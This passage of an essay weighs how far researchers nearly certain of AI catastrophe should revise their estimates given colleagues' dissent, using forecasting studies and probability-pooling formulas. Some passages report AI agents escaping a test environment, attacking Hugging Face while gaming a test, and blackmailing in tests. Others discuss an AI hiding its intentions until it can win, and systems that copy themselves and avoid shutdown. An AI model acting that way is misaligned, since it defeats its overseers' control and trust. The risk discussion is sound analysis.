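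Another commenter thought "alignment by default" could mean either that developers produce systems with a precise concern for human values or that they produce systems that are only roughly decent, as people are to one another. Systems of the second kind might spare humanity but keep nearly all power and resources for themselves. Doom includes permanent disempowerment, so a critic who shows only that AI would probably let people live hasn't justified a low estimate of doom.

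Yudkowsky and Soares had responded on their website to the hope that near misses will serve as warnings. They say warnings may come, but people have to prepare now to make use of them. They note that early warnings, such as blackmail by AI systems in tests, have not stopped development, and that governments didn't respond to covid by tightening the rules for laboratories. The reviewer replied that an AI that had killed millions of people or taken over a city would provoke a much stronger reaction.

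The review records one change of mind. The reviewer had thought that advanced models could run only in data centres, then learned that they might soon run on a personal computer. This raised the reviewer's estimate of the probability that AI would be able to kill everyone from 70% to 80%, which by itself raises the overall figure by about a seventh. The book's arguments hadn't moved the reviewer towards the pessimists on this point.

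The review also lists several respected people with much higher estimates, including Lifland at about a third, as a reason for more worry. But the reviewer was wary of deferring to them, partly on the grounds that deference would have worked badly for other existential risks. A pessimist who discounts colleagues at 10% is likewise declining to defer, in this case to people with lower estimates.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

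New events are evidence that both sides can see, and some researchers have said in advance what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 21 AI experts and three superforecasters helped to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views of AI risk. In the institute's 2023 study, one of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar body would find systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory had, while the concerned participants would worry less if years passed without any.

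OpenAI's agents demonstrated some of this when they escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But they were mainly trying to game the test, not to survive or take power, so a sceptic could reasonably move only part of the way. The study's final estimates date from 2023, so they can't show whether the attack moved its sceptics at all.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar event in the 2021 dialogues. He mostly expected a sensible AI on its way to superintelligence to hide its intentions until it was very confident of winning, but he allowed that a young system might escape onto the internet too early. He said the course of events was much harder to predict than the outcome. An early, clumsy escape therefore gives him little reason to lower his estimate. It also gives him little reason to raise it, because no particular sequence of events is much evidence for a view that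 allows almost any of them.

Recent public statements don't show convergence. When Christiano and Hubinger warned of the danger in September 2026, Christiano gave no number to compare with his 2023 estimate of 10–20%, and press reports of the warnings don't mention how much the summer's incidents had changed either man's mind. The latest AI Impacts survey has comparable numbers, with a mean about two points higher than in 2023, but researchers answered it in December 2024, before those incidents. Even if everyone's estimates have risen since then, that would not show that researchers who are nearly certain of catastrophe and their colleagues have been learning from each other.

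In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament questions whose outcomes were known with their estimates of various long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. The results give neither pessimists nor sceptics a reason to think that better forecasters share their view. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. More outcomes will be known in 2030, but even if one side has clearly been more accurate by then, it might be no better at judging what happens in 2100.

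### Why dissent survives argument

Researchers in other fields also find it hard to change their opponents' minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with people they disagreed with whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought their theories had become more precise without either side winning. The AI studies similarly clarified the dispute but left the estimates almost unchanged.

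Different priors would explain this without anyone being at fault, but the concerned group's picture of extinct mammals and the sceptics' picture of slow change are not priors in Aumann's strict sense, because both rest on historical evidence that everyone can examine. The groups disagree about which part of the past AI most resembles, and somebody can be wrong about that. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on interviews about AI from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, sorts the premises of such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This helps because some premises are easier to settle than others. Researchers can agree on a definition of doom in an afternoon, but there may be no direct way to test a causal claim about what training does to a superintelligence until somebody has built one.

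If the gap does come from priors in the strict sense, a pessimist who thinks any prior is rational may keep her 99% estimate. But she can no longer claim that her colleagues have missed something decisive, because they have reasoned correctly from a different prior. If she instead thinks rational people must share priors, at least one of them has the wrong prior, and she needs a reason to believe it isn't her.

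Karger and colleagues favour a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement in the tournament, which is that participants were looking for support for what they already believed, especially when the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. They say this lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence as ideal Bayesians. Consistent with their explanation, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be. The contrast between their long-run and short-run forecasts could also reflect a sincere belief that AI will be manageable for some years and then suddenly won't be. The overestimate is harder to excuse, because it means they misjudged how persuasive their case is.

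If people on both sides mostly ignore arguments, a colleague's failure to change his mind is weaker evidence that the pessimist's argument is bad, because a good argument might not have persuaded him either. The pessimist can't use this to protect her estimate, because her own failure to change her mind after hearing his reply is equally weak evidence that the reply is bad.

The institute's second study also found that both groups considered it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If each researcher waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, estimates could stay the same for years after the arguments for them have weakened. Pessimists can't find out how many of their allies have private doubts unless some of those allies say so.

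## Calculating the revision

A pessimist who accepts that her colleagues' dissent should lower her estimate must still decide by how much. Suppose she puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 99% and a colleague puts it at 20%. Assume for now that she has no reason to trust his judgment less than her own. Three common formulas would give her a revised estimate of about 60%, 83% or 96%.

| Formula | Calculation | Her new estimate | When it is correct |
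|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (0.99 + 0.20) / 2 | 59.5% | Exactly one of their models of AI is right, and each is equally likely to be |
| Average the logarithms of the odds | Odds of √(99 × 1/4), or about 5 | 83% | They have separate evidence, start from even odds and both overstate their log-odds by a factor of two |
| Multiply the odds | Odds of 99 × 1/4, or about 25 | 96% | They have separate evidence, start from even odds and report it accurately |

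Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derived the conditions in the last column and checked them with simulations. They also proved that, for two people, each of these formulas gives more than 50% exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Her colleague would therefore have to be below 1% for any of the three to put doom below 50%. Whether she can stay nearly certain depends on which formula she uses.

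The two averages differ because they measure distance differently. 99% and 99.99% are less than one percentage point apart, so if the pessimist had started at 99.99%, the ordinary average would be 60% instead of 59.5%. But the odds at 99.99% are about a hundred times the odds at 99%, so the log-odds average would rise from 83% to 98%.

With ordinary averaging, the result depends on the order in which the pessimist meets dissenters. If she averages her estimate with that of the colleague at 20%, then averages the result with another's 60%, she finishes just under 60%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she finishes just under 50%. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) lists this among several faults of averaging. For a single question like doom, she can avoid the problem by keeping a list of everyone's original estimates and averaging them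 all at once.

### How much weight a benign model can have

Averaging probabilities makes most sense when each figure describes a different case and only one case is real. Tammet and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a yes-or-no question about "Cambridge" without saying which one. If the probability of a yes is 30% for the English city and 80% for the one in Massachusetts, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%.

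A dispute about AI catastrophe is similar when each person's estimate comes from a model of how AI development goes. The pessimist can think that either her model or her colleague's is right without thinking that the truth lies in between. Lewis likewise argues that when experts fall into camps, intermediate positions become less plausible, but an outsider still can't tell which camp is right.

She doesn't have to give the two models equal weight. If w is the probability that her own model is right, her overall estimate is

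w × 0.99 + (1 − w) × 0.20.

Her estimate stays near-certain, at 95% or more, only if w is at least 0.75/0.79, or about 0.95, which leaves about 5% of the weight or less for the benign model. If the benign model gets 10% of the weight, her estimate falls to 91%, and if it gets 25%, her estimate falls to 79%.

The limit depends little on the details of either model. If the benign model implied no risk, it could have at most 4% of the weight, compared with about 8% for the peer at 50% in the earlier example. If the pessimist's own model made catastrophe certain, a rival model at 20% could have at most 6.25%. To stay above 95%, she has to be at least about 94% sure that nothing like the rival model is right, including versions nobody has written down.

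She has to apply the formula to her model's unadjusted estimate. If she has already adjusted it for the chance that the model is wrong, she will count the same doubt twice. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Sempere suggests asking whether the model is roughly correct, whether its concepts are solid enough to support a chain of inferences, and what the risk would be if it is wrong. He has a weak impression that some of the people most worried about AI skip this step. His own estimate of doom is about 10%.

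The colleague's 20% may also be a mixture. He would reach it by giving about 81% of his weight to a benign model that implies a 2% risk and the rest to the pessimist's model, which implies 99%. In that case, the pessimist should use the 2% in her calculation, since she has already counted her own model. That lowers the limit from 5% to about 4%.

### Multiplying the odds

Averaging can't make two people more confident than either was alone, though sometimes they should be. Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% sure of a dose and asks an equally good colleague to work it out separately. The colleague reaches the same dose and is 96% sure. Their average is 96.5%, so averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident even though the colleague agreed. Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule that puts both doctors above 99.8%.

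The rule multiplies the pessimist's odds by her colleague's odds. It treats his credence as evidence, and assumes that the chance of his reporting q is proportional to q if catastrophe is coming and to 1 − q if it isn't. A report of 20% is then a quarter as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so a pessimist who starts at 99% sees her odds fall from 99 to 24.75, and her estimate falls to about 96%. A report of 70% multiplies her odds by 7/3 and raises her estimate to about 99.6%, even though the colleague who gave it is much less worried than she is.

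Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, compare the two methods for credences of 40% and 80%, which Lewis gave to Beatrice and Adam. Averaging gives 60%, and multiplying gives about 73%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, base the choice of method partly on whether people are relying on shared or private information. For opinions about objective chances, *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Lewis's friends have already told each other everything they know about the tree, which is a strong reason against multiplying in their case. A pessimist who already has her colleague's evidence would also count it twice if she multiplied.

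Easwaran and colleagues show that if several people adjust their odds for the same fact and then multiply those odds together, the result wrongly counts the fact once for each person. Alignment researchers have mostly read the same papers. If the argument from evolution doubled both researchers' odds of doom, multiplying those odds would count the argument twice, and the pessimist would treat her colleague's partial agreement as new support for doom.

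The rule's other assumption is that someone without evidence would start at even odds. A colleague at 50% then tells the pessimist nothing and leaves her at exactly 99%. Easwaran and colleagues correct for this with an example about friends planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. A friend who puts the chance of sun at 80% has added nothing to what everybody knew. If D is the odds that the shared background supports, the corrected rule is

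new odds = her odds × his odds / D.

| Shared starting point | D | Her estimate after a colleague reports 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 99.6% |
| 50% | 1 | 96% |
| 90% | 9 | 73% |

In the first row, a dissenter at 20% makes her more confident of catastrophe. His figure is above the starting point, so he must have found some evidence for catastrophe, and the formula adds it to hers. In the last row, the same figure is strong evidence against catastrophe, because he must have found enough evidence to lower his estimate from 90% to 20%.

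Alignment researchers have never agreed on a starting point. Someone who starts from how rarely a new technology has threatened to kill everyone would choose a very low one, while someone who includes the published arguments might choose a high one. The two researchers disagree about what those arguments support, so the pessimist can't use this formula to defend 96% unless she defends her choice of D.

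Easwaran and colleagues suggest a better method for people who share their evidence. They imagine two meteorologists who have the same data and know that it supports either a 40% or a 60% chance of rain. Each is 75% sure which figure is right. Each one's opinion is evidence to the other about what the data support, so they multiply their odds of having read the data correctly. If both favour 60%, the combined estimate is a 58% chance of rain, and further agreement could never raise it above 60%.

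The pessimist could do the same. Suppose she and her colleague both think that the arguments, read correctly, support a probability of doom of either 99.9% or 10%. Her estimate of 99% then means she is about 99% sure of the 99.9% reading, while his estimate of 20% means he is about 11% sure of it. Multiplying their odds on that reading makes her about 93% sure of it and puts her estimate of doom at about 93%. That is three points lower than she would get by multiplying their odds of doom directly, and low enough that she is no longer nearly certain of doom.

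### How many dissenters, and how many opinions

Most pessimists face many dissenters, and the effect of each depends on how much likelier his low estimate is if doom isn't coming. Imagine that 40% of capable researchers who know the arguments would give a low estimate if doom were coming, and 60% would if it weren't. Each dissent is then two-thirds as likely when doom is true as when it is false. After n independent dissents, her odds are

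99 × (2/3)^n.

Two dissents lower her estimate from 99% to about 98%, a change she might hardly notice. Five lower it to 93%, and ten lower it to about 63%. In *What should we do when we disagree?*, Lackey (2010) argues that philosophers who defend holding firm have trouble explaining why many independent dissenters should eventually make someone revise her view if one dissenter needn't. This kind of calculation meets that challenge because, as Kelly said about the mathematician, even the first dissent counts for something.

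The result is sensitive to the ratio. If each dissent were nine-tenths as likely when doom is true as when it is false, ten dissents would leave the pessimist's estimate at 97%. If each were half as likely, ten would lower her estimate to about 9%. A pessimist who says that the case for doom is hard to follow can justify a ratio near one, since she expects many capable people to reject the case even if it is right.

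Multiplying the ratios assumes that the dissents are independent, conditional on whether AI catastrophe will happen. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that which one applies depends on the evidence people share and how they influence each other.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman warned against "going by the numbers" when experts disagree, partly because followers who repeat a leader add no weight to the leader's opinion. Kelly's example of the Oxford and Harvard philosophers illustrates the same danger. *When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions always holds. A middle case matters for AI. A student who checks her mentor's argument for mistakes before adopting his estimate adds some weight to it, because she might have found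 one, but less than somebody who reached the same figure independently.

*Belief dependence* (2019) suggests asking whether one should have expected in advance that the experts would agree. If their agreement was certain beforehand, twenty experts' opinions provide only as much evidence as one. A pessimist could apply this test to employees of an AI company whose founder is an optimist. If she thinks 97% of them would give low estimates when catastrophe isn't coming and 95% would when it is, one more employee's low estimate reduces her odds of catastrophe only from 99:1 to about 97:1. She should make the same calculation for a new MIRI recruit who agrees with Yudkowsky.

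A simple formula gives a rough count of independent opinions. If n people's errors each have the same spread and any two have a correlation of r, the average of their answers is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. Ten people with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two. The next table uses this number in place of n in the pessimist's calculation, with each dissent still two-thirds as likely if doom is true.

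| Correlation r | Ten dissenters count as | Her estimate after ten | Any number of dissenters counts as at most | Her estimate at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 63% | No limit | Approaches 0% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 92% | 10 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 96% | 5 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 98% | 2 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 98.5% | 1 | 98.5% |

The size of the revision depends heavily on the correlation. If it is 0.5, a thousand dissenters would still leave her estimate at about 98%, so she could reasonably remain nearly certain even if almost everyone disagreed with her. If it is 0.1, ten dissenters would lower her estimate below 95%.

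The formula comes from averaging measurements, so using it to count evidence about catastrophe is only an approximation. Easwaran and colleagues do something similar when they count five partly dependent peers as three by raising each one's odds to the power of 3/5. They leave open whether any simple formula handles dependence well in general. Nobody has measured r for alignment researchers, and it is easy to overestimate. It is the correlation between people's errors, and people who have all judged the evidence well will agree without having copied anyone. A pessimist who infers a high r just because her critics agree has assumed that they are wrong.

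Some dissenters are more independent than others. Christiano's and Barnett's reasons for lower estimates overlap on the comparison with evolution, but Christiano accepts far more of the pessimists' case. Three critics who reject different premises give the pessimist more evidence than ten who all cite the same essay. But even critics with different reasons may share a mistaken assumption that none of them states.

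### Which arguments people find and spread

Counting opinions carefully doesn't correct for one side having put more work into its arguments. Sempere worries that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is extremely dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. He quotes members of his forecasting group, who compare this with Christianity. Full-time apologists outnumber full-time critics, so an outsider who reads both sides may find the apologists better prepared whether or not God exists.

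The same thing can happen to a researcher who weighs every argument fairly. Suppose there are ten independent arguments for doom, each of which doubles the odds, and ten against it, each of which halves them. Someone who started at even odds and knew all twenty would end at 50%. But if researchers have found nine of the arguments for doom and only three of those against, a perfect reasoner who started at even odds and knew only those twelve would end at 64 to 1, or 98.5%. Rechecking the twelve won't reveal the problem, because each of them is sound.

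The forecasters Sempere quotes attribute such an imbalance to the selection Garfinkel suspected, in which people who find the case for doom weak leave to work on something else. A departing neuroscientist or machine learning engineer may give a pessimist a poor argument that she can easily answer, though he might have found a better one if he had worked on the question for as long as she has. She could win every such debate and still have an estimate that is too high.

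Sempere also thinks social pressure distorts estimates. He notes that people often become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety organisations are based, and suspects that local leaders treat high estimates as a sign of rationality. Their change of view is weak evidence of social pressure, because newcomers may also hear better arguments and meet people who know more about current AI systems. He warns that he is partly reacting to his imperfect understanding of what a few organisations taught between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody believes now.

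Selection alone doesn't show that a view is wrong. Defenders of evolution have also compiled long lists of replies to creationists, and most biologists find creationism too implausible to spend time on. One of the forecasters therefore suggests looking at other signs, such as how people's views tend to change as they become better informed.

Similar effects push estimates down elsewhere. People who are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone may refuse to work for the companies building it, so those who do work there will be more optimistic on average. The companies also have more money than their critics and good reasons to publicise reassuring arguments. A pessimist who discounts dissenters at AI companies for these reasons must equally discount allies whose organisations exist to warn about AI.

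Selection can even make a dissenter's opinion stronger evidence. If people mostly join the alignment field because they are worried, a low estimate from someone who has worked in it for ten years is more surprising than the same estimate from a machine learning engineer. By the same reasoning, a high estimate from an engineer with a career to protect should worry people more than one from a researcher who was alarmed before she joined the field.

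### Allies, and the matching duty on optimists

A pessimist who counts her critics also has to count the colleagues who agree with her. Lackey objects to views on which a single dissenting peer carries a lot of weight even when many other peers agree with you. In the example with ten dissenters, a researcher has a 60% chance of giving a high estimate if doom is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't, so each ally multiplies the odds of doom by 3/2 and cancels one dissenter. Ten dissenters and four allies would leave the pessimist at about 90%, compared with 63% with the ten dissenters alone.

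If everyone judges independently and is equally reliable, only the difference in number between the two sides matters. Easwaran and colleagues point out that a jury vote of 10 to 0 is then as strong evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. This seems wrong to many people, perhaps because it is hard to believe that 2,010 people judged independently.

High and low estimates need not be equally informative. Suppose 20% of capable researchers would be nearly certain of catastrophe if it were coming, and 10% would be if it were not. A researcher at 99% would then double her odds for each colleague who is also nearly certain and reduce them by a ninth for each who isn't, so one who agrees would offset about six who don't. Near-certain researchers could use this to explain why being in a minority doesn't trouble them much, but the calculation requires that the colleagues who agree reached their estimates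 separately and that she hadn't already relied on their judgment to arrive at 99%.

She also has to adjust for correlation among her allies, as she does for the dissenters. Suppose the views of her ten dissenters have a correlation of 0.2, and those of her four allies, who all trained at one institute, have a correlation of 0.8. The dissenters then count as 3.6 independent opinions and the allies as 1.2, which leaves her estimate at about 97%. If she adjusts the number of dissenters but counts all four allies in full, her estimate ends up higher than it started, at 99.2%, even though ten of her fourteen colleagues disagree with her.

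The same arithmetic applies to an optimist who puts the chance of doom at 1% and meets a colleague at 80%.

| Calculation | Pessimist at 99%, dissenter at 20% | Optimist at 1%, dissenter at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Average of the log-odds | 83% | 17% |
| Product of the odds | 96% | 4% |
| Most weight for the rival model | About 5%, to stay at 95% or above | About 5%, to stay at 5% or below |
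| Ten independent dissents instead of one | 63% | 37% |

The last row assumes that each worried colleague is one and a half times as likely to give a high estimate if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. An optimist who tells pessimists to defer to their critics must therefore revise his own estimate just as far when his critics are equally numerous and independent. With a revised estimate of 37%, he would consider AI one of the greatest dangers humanity faces.

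He might reply that the two cases are not symmetrical, because new technologies almost never wipe out a species and 1% is already generous. But if he multiplies odds, a lower shared starting point means he has to revise further toward his critics' estimates. If the optimist and a colleague both started at 10% and the colleague has reached 80%, the colleague must have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and the corrected formula raises the optimist's estimate from 1% to about 27%. He can answer that his colleague has no separate evidence and has only misread the arguments they share, but then he has to show why he isn't the one misreading them.

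The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study finished with a median estimate of 0.12%, and the concerned group with 20%. Multiplying the two groups' odds from an even starting point would lower a typical sceptic's estimate to 0.03%, even though the concerned colleague thinks doom is about 170 times as likely, because any figure below 50% counts as evidence against doom under this formula. A plain average of the two medians gives about 10%, and an average of the log-odds gives about 1.7%. Either average would raise the sceptic's estimate more than tenfold. The plain average would halve the concerned colleague's estimate, and the log-odds average would cut it by more than nine-tenths.

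## Reporting and acting on the revised estimate

Suppose a pessimist's calculation lowers her estimate from 99% to 80%. She can honestly publish both figures, 99% as her independent impression and 80% as her all-things-considered credence. She should use the 80% when deciding what to do.

In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird (2021) recommends keeping track of both your own impression and the belief you hold after taking other people's views into account. He also recommends saying which one you are giving, and being willing to state your own impression even when people with more expertise disagree. His own impression, for example, is that a dystopia humanity can't recover from may plausibly be more likely than extinction. Few people who have thought a lot about such risks seem to agree, so he holds the view less firmly when he makes career decisions, but he still tells people about it.

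The pessimist might write: "On my own reading of the arguments, there's a 99% chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. Because some colleagues know those arguments and aren't convinced, I lower that to 80%." She should also say whether anyone else's opinion went into the 99%. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) advises people to name their sources, so that listeners don't count one person's opinion twice. If she is at 99% partly because she trusts Yudkowsky, the 99% isn't her independent impression.

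### Why publish the higher figure

Aird wants people to report their own impressions partly to avoid information cascades, in which people adopt the conclusions of those who spoke earlier, so later opinions add no new information. Suppose 21 researchers decide in turn whether the case for near-certainty is sound, and each researcher's own judgment is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If they all publish their own judgments, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. If each instead publishes the answer that seems more likely given her own judgment and the answers already published, and goes with her own judgment in a tie, then once one answer leads by two, everyone after that repeats it. The group then settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time.

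The later researchers have good reason to follow the crowd, since doing so makes them right about 84% of the time instead of 70%. The group does worse only because they don't report their own readings.

Reporting a single estimate without saying whether it already accounts for disagreement can also lead readers to adjust for disagreement twice. For example, a researcher might lower her estimate from 99% to 80% because others disagree with it. A reader who halves every alarming estimate for the same reason would then arrive at 40%, when halving her original estimate would have given about 50%.

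Some readers do discount in this way. A commenter on Sempere's sceptical post, who works at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described partly deferring "at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and give high estimates. The commenter finds their arguments pretty persuasive and reaches a "middlingly high" probability, then lowers it to about 5% because of worries like Sempere's about selection and social pressure. If "middlingly high" means 30%, the discount divides the odds by about eight. Anyone who sees only the 5% can't tell what probability the commenter started from or how much they discounted it.

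The commenter also pointed out that if readers discount worried researchers' estimates, those researchers have an incentive to exaggerate so that readers end up closer to what they actually believe. Another commenter accepted that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it. Publishing both figures would weaken this incentive, because readers would know which doubts the researcher had already allowed for.

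It may be hard to keep the two figures separate for years. Emrik, commenting on Aird's post, thinks other people's opinions will almost certainly influence a person's own impressions. He suggested elsewhere that someone making a high-stakes decision should use all the available evidence, including other people's opinions, while an expert whom others rely on should concentrate on arguments and observations and be reluctant to move towards other experts' views. An alignment researcher often has both roles, so she needs both figures even if she can't separate them perfectly.

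### What deference costs

A pessimist who moves to 80% because her colleagues disagree doesn't learn what they know. *Dangers of deference* (2022) objects first that an opinion taken from someone else lacks the detail that produced it, so it is a poor guide to action and to responding to new evidence. Suppose a new experiment shows that good behaviour learned in training carries over to unfamiliar tasks. If the pessimist came down to 80% because she now accepts part of Christiano's argument about training, she can work out how much further to move. But if she moved only because he is clever and disagrees with her, she doesn't know whether his optimism depended on results like this one.

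*Deferring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) describes the same problem as one of bandwidth. For example, Sarah may do worse by deferring to Aditi, even if Aditi would make a better decision herself, because Sarah can't explain the whole situation or Aditi can't give a detailed enough answer. In the extreme case, Sarah guesses what Aditi would say from an article Sarah has read. Cotton-Barratt thinks this matters more for questions about what to do than for questions of fact. A pessimist can therefore have good reason to adopt a colleague's probability without trying to guess which experiments the colleague would run.

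Deference can also slow learning. Cotton-Barratt points out that people who act on their own models find out sooner where those models fail. He still recommends deferring on topics you don't hope to master, and early on in an established subject, while staying curious about why the experts are right. But his advice doesn't cover fields that haven't yet agreed on what counts as progress, where he is less sure what to recommend. Alignment is arguably one of these, since its researchers disagree about whether the field is making any progress.

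When many people defer, their work becomes too similar. Suppose three of ten researchers think one approach to alignment is the most promising and seven prefer another. If they all adopt the majority's view and act on it, nobody works on the first approach or produces the arguments or results that might have shown it was right. One of Aird's readers therefore suggested that people choose their work by their own impressions, so that the field's effort would roughly match its range of opinion. Aird replied that this would not always work, because people's skills differ. If Alice favours one project and Bob another, but each is better suited to the other's project, both may do more good by swapping. He also thought people could take their uncertainty into account and spread their efforts.

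*The problem of graceful deference* (2025) gives an example from AI safety. Its writer worked on decision theory in 2016 and wishes he had told people that he did so mainly because Yudkowsky did, because it seemed interesting and because he himself knew mathematics. He suspects that deference to Yudkowsky led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build artificial general intelligence. He doesn't think people had to stop deferring to avoid this. If they had said "mainly because Yudkowsky thinks so", critics could have answered Yudkowsky instead of an apparent consensus. Wei Dai, who had criticised some of Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, objected that people planning careers in AI safety could have become experts on these questions themselves. The writer replied that becoming an expert on just one of them could take a career.

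In this example people deferred to the field's best-known pessimist, so the harm done by deference is no reason to prefer high estimates to low ones. The harm also lies more in what people study and say than in what they believe. A pessimist who wants to keep studying the sharp left turn doesn't have to be 99% sure that it will happen. Cotton-Barratt thinks people should be happy to work on an employer's agenda without being fully convinced by it, because otherwise they are often pressured to believe in it. The same applies to the pessimist's work on her own agenda. At 80%, or even 30%, she has ample reason to continue, and she understands her own model better than anyone else's.

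### Taking advice from whole worldviews

In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) argues that people go wrong when they combine probabilities from different worldviews before deciding what to do. The example is someone applying to MIT. One worldview implies that she will probably get in but regret going, and another that she will probably be rejected but would love it there. Suppose the first gives a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy if admitted, and the second reverses the figures. On either view, the chance that she gets in and is happy is 9%. If she averages each probability separately, she gets 50% for both and a 25% chance overall, which is higher than either view allows.

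A pessimist could make this mistake about interpretability. One colleague might think researchers will learn to read an AI system's motives but companies will ignore what they find, while another thinks companies would listen but researchers won't learn to read the motives. Averaging their answers to each question separately would make interpretability look more useful than either colleague thinks it is.

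Ngo would instead have her work out what each worldview recommends and then combine the recommendations. She could imagine a parliament where each worldview gets votes in proportion to its weight, and a policy's chance of being chosen depends on its votes. Or she could give each worldview a share of her budget. Each would then have the most influence on the decisions that matter most under that worldview, and less on the others. Ngo would set the weights by how useful a worldview's recommendations are likely to be, using its record of predictions only as a proxy. He thinks overconfidence often does little harm to the recommendations, since a worldview may rank the options in the same order at 90% as at 45%. He also hopes his method will discourage people from deferring to one another in circles.

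He admits that it is harder to check whether advice was good than whether a prediction came true, and that perfect bargaining between worldviews would require mutual understanding, which is the work he hoped to avoid. He answers that people find rough compromises easy to think about.

Shah had argued with Ngo about this under Garfinkel's post. He accepted that dividing resources among worldviews was reasonable, but said that the weights then serve the same purpose as credences. Lowering a worldview's weight from 50% to 30% takes away a fifth of the total resources. Ngo thought bargaining would soften the effect, because each worldview would keep control of its highest priorities. Shah replied that all the worldviews need money and time, and that bargaining stops them from working against each other but doesn't give any of them more of either.

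Shah's reply seems right, so a pessimist who uses Ngo's method must still decide how much weight her colleagues deserve. If she gives a benign model a quarter of the weight, she no longer has to turn this into an estimate of 79%, but she has to spend roughly a quarter of her budget as that model recommends. If she spends nothing that way, she is acting as if she were certain that the model is useless.

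### Which choices change between 60% and 99%

Lowering the estimated chance of doom from 99% to 60% cuts it by about 40% but makes the estimated chance of survival 40 times as high. The revision can therefore greatly change choices that depend on the chance of survival, but it has little effect on those that depend mainly on the chance of doom.

The table compares two projects. The first would prevent one in ten of the catastrophes AI would otherwise cause. The second would prevent human extinction from some other cause, such as an engineered pandemic, and has lasting value only if AI doesn't cause a catastrophe anyway.

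| Estimate of doom | Reduction in doom from the AI project | Share of its value the other project keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 80% |
| 60% | 6 points | 40% |
| 80% | 8 points | 20% |
| 95% | 9.5 points | 5% |
| 99% | 9.9 points | 1% |

Treating AI as an urgent danger makes sense in every row of the table. At 60%, the AI project is still worth about three fifths of its value at 99%, and few people would abandon it over that difference. Ngo similarly argued, in his debate with Shah, that a factor of two should rarely decide a grant in a field as uncertain as alignment. Another commenter disagreed because funders sometimes choose between opposing strategies, each of which might cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

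Spending on other risks is more sensitive to the estimate. Shah asked whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be about 99.99%, which would divide the value of preventing an extinction-level pandemic by 10,000. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, so he would divide that value by less than two. At 99.5%, the figure Vox reported for Yudkowsky, the divisor is 200. Ngo objected that Shah had left out how much good extra money for AI would do, and inferred that Yudkowsky thought it would do very little. A near-certain pessimist may therefore see little value in either kind of spending. She would still have reason to prevent a pandemic that might kill millions of people next year, even if she expected AI to kill everyone later.

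The choice between technical research and a halt depends on more than the overall estimate of catastrophe. Suppose two researchers both put that estimate at 60%. One thinks superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal but sees only a 60% chance that anybody will build it. The other is sure that somebody will build it and thinks it has a 40% chance of going well. The first would lose almost nothing from a permanent halt, but the second would give up a 40% chance of a good outcome. A temporary halt would only delay that outcome, so the second might still support one if researchers could use the time to reduce the risk. To decide whether to support a halt, the pessimist needs her estimate of how likely superintelligence is to be fatal if built, revised for her colleagues' doubts about that question but not for their doubts about whether anybody will build it.

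The pessimist also needs to know what technical research can achieve. Shah would give more than a 50% chance that a representative set of alignment papers would help someone become an effective researcher, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would give less than 1%. Lowering her estimate from 99% to 60% wouldn't settle which of them is right. But if she is at 60% because she gives real weight to Christiano's view that researchers can learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, she should want somebody to run those experiments, even if she also campaigns for a halt.

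Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that excessively high estimates do harm in three ways. They can lead people to neglect other dangers, including other existential risks from AI. They can make people in the field anxious and alienated. They can also make the field look irrational, cultish or even threatening, which makes it harder to recruit and keep people. He later added a small risk that someone who expects everyone to die soon will do something drastic and harmful.

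None of this is evidence that 99% is too high. If doom is that likely, a calmer and better-regarded field would be mistaken, and an estimate that is too low also does harm, for example by leading to too little safety research. But Garfinkel's reasons do show why the pessimist should be careful about which figure she gives to newcomers, funders and journalists. He thought people who express a lot of uncertainty about strange and extreme claims often find it easier to be taken seriously, but he also said nobody should misrepresent how worried they are. She would misrepresent her own worry if she presented 80% as her reading of the arguments, or let people think that 99% already allowed for her colleagues' dissent.
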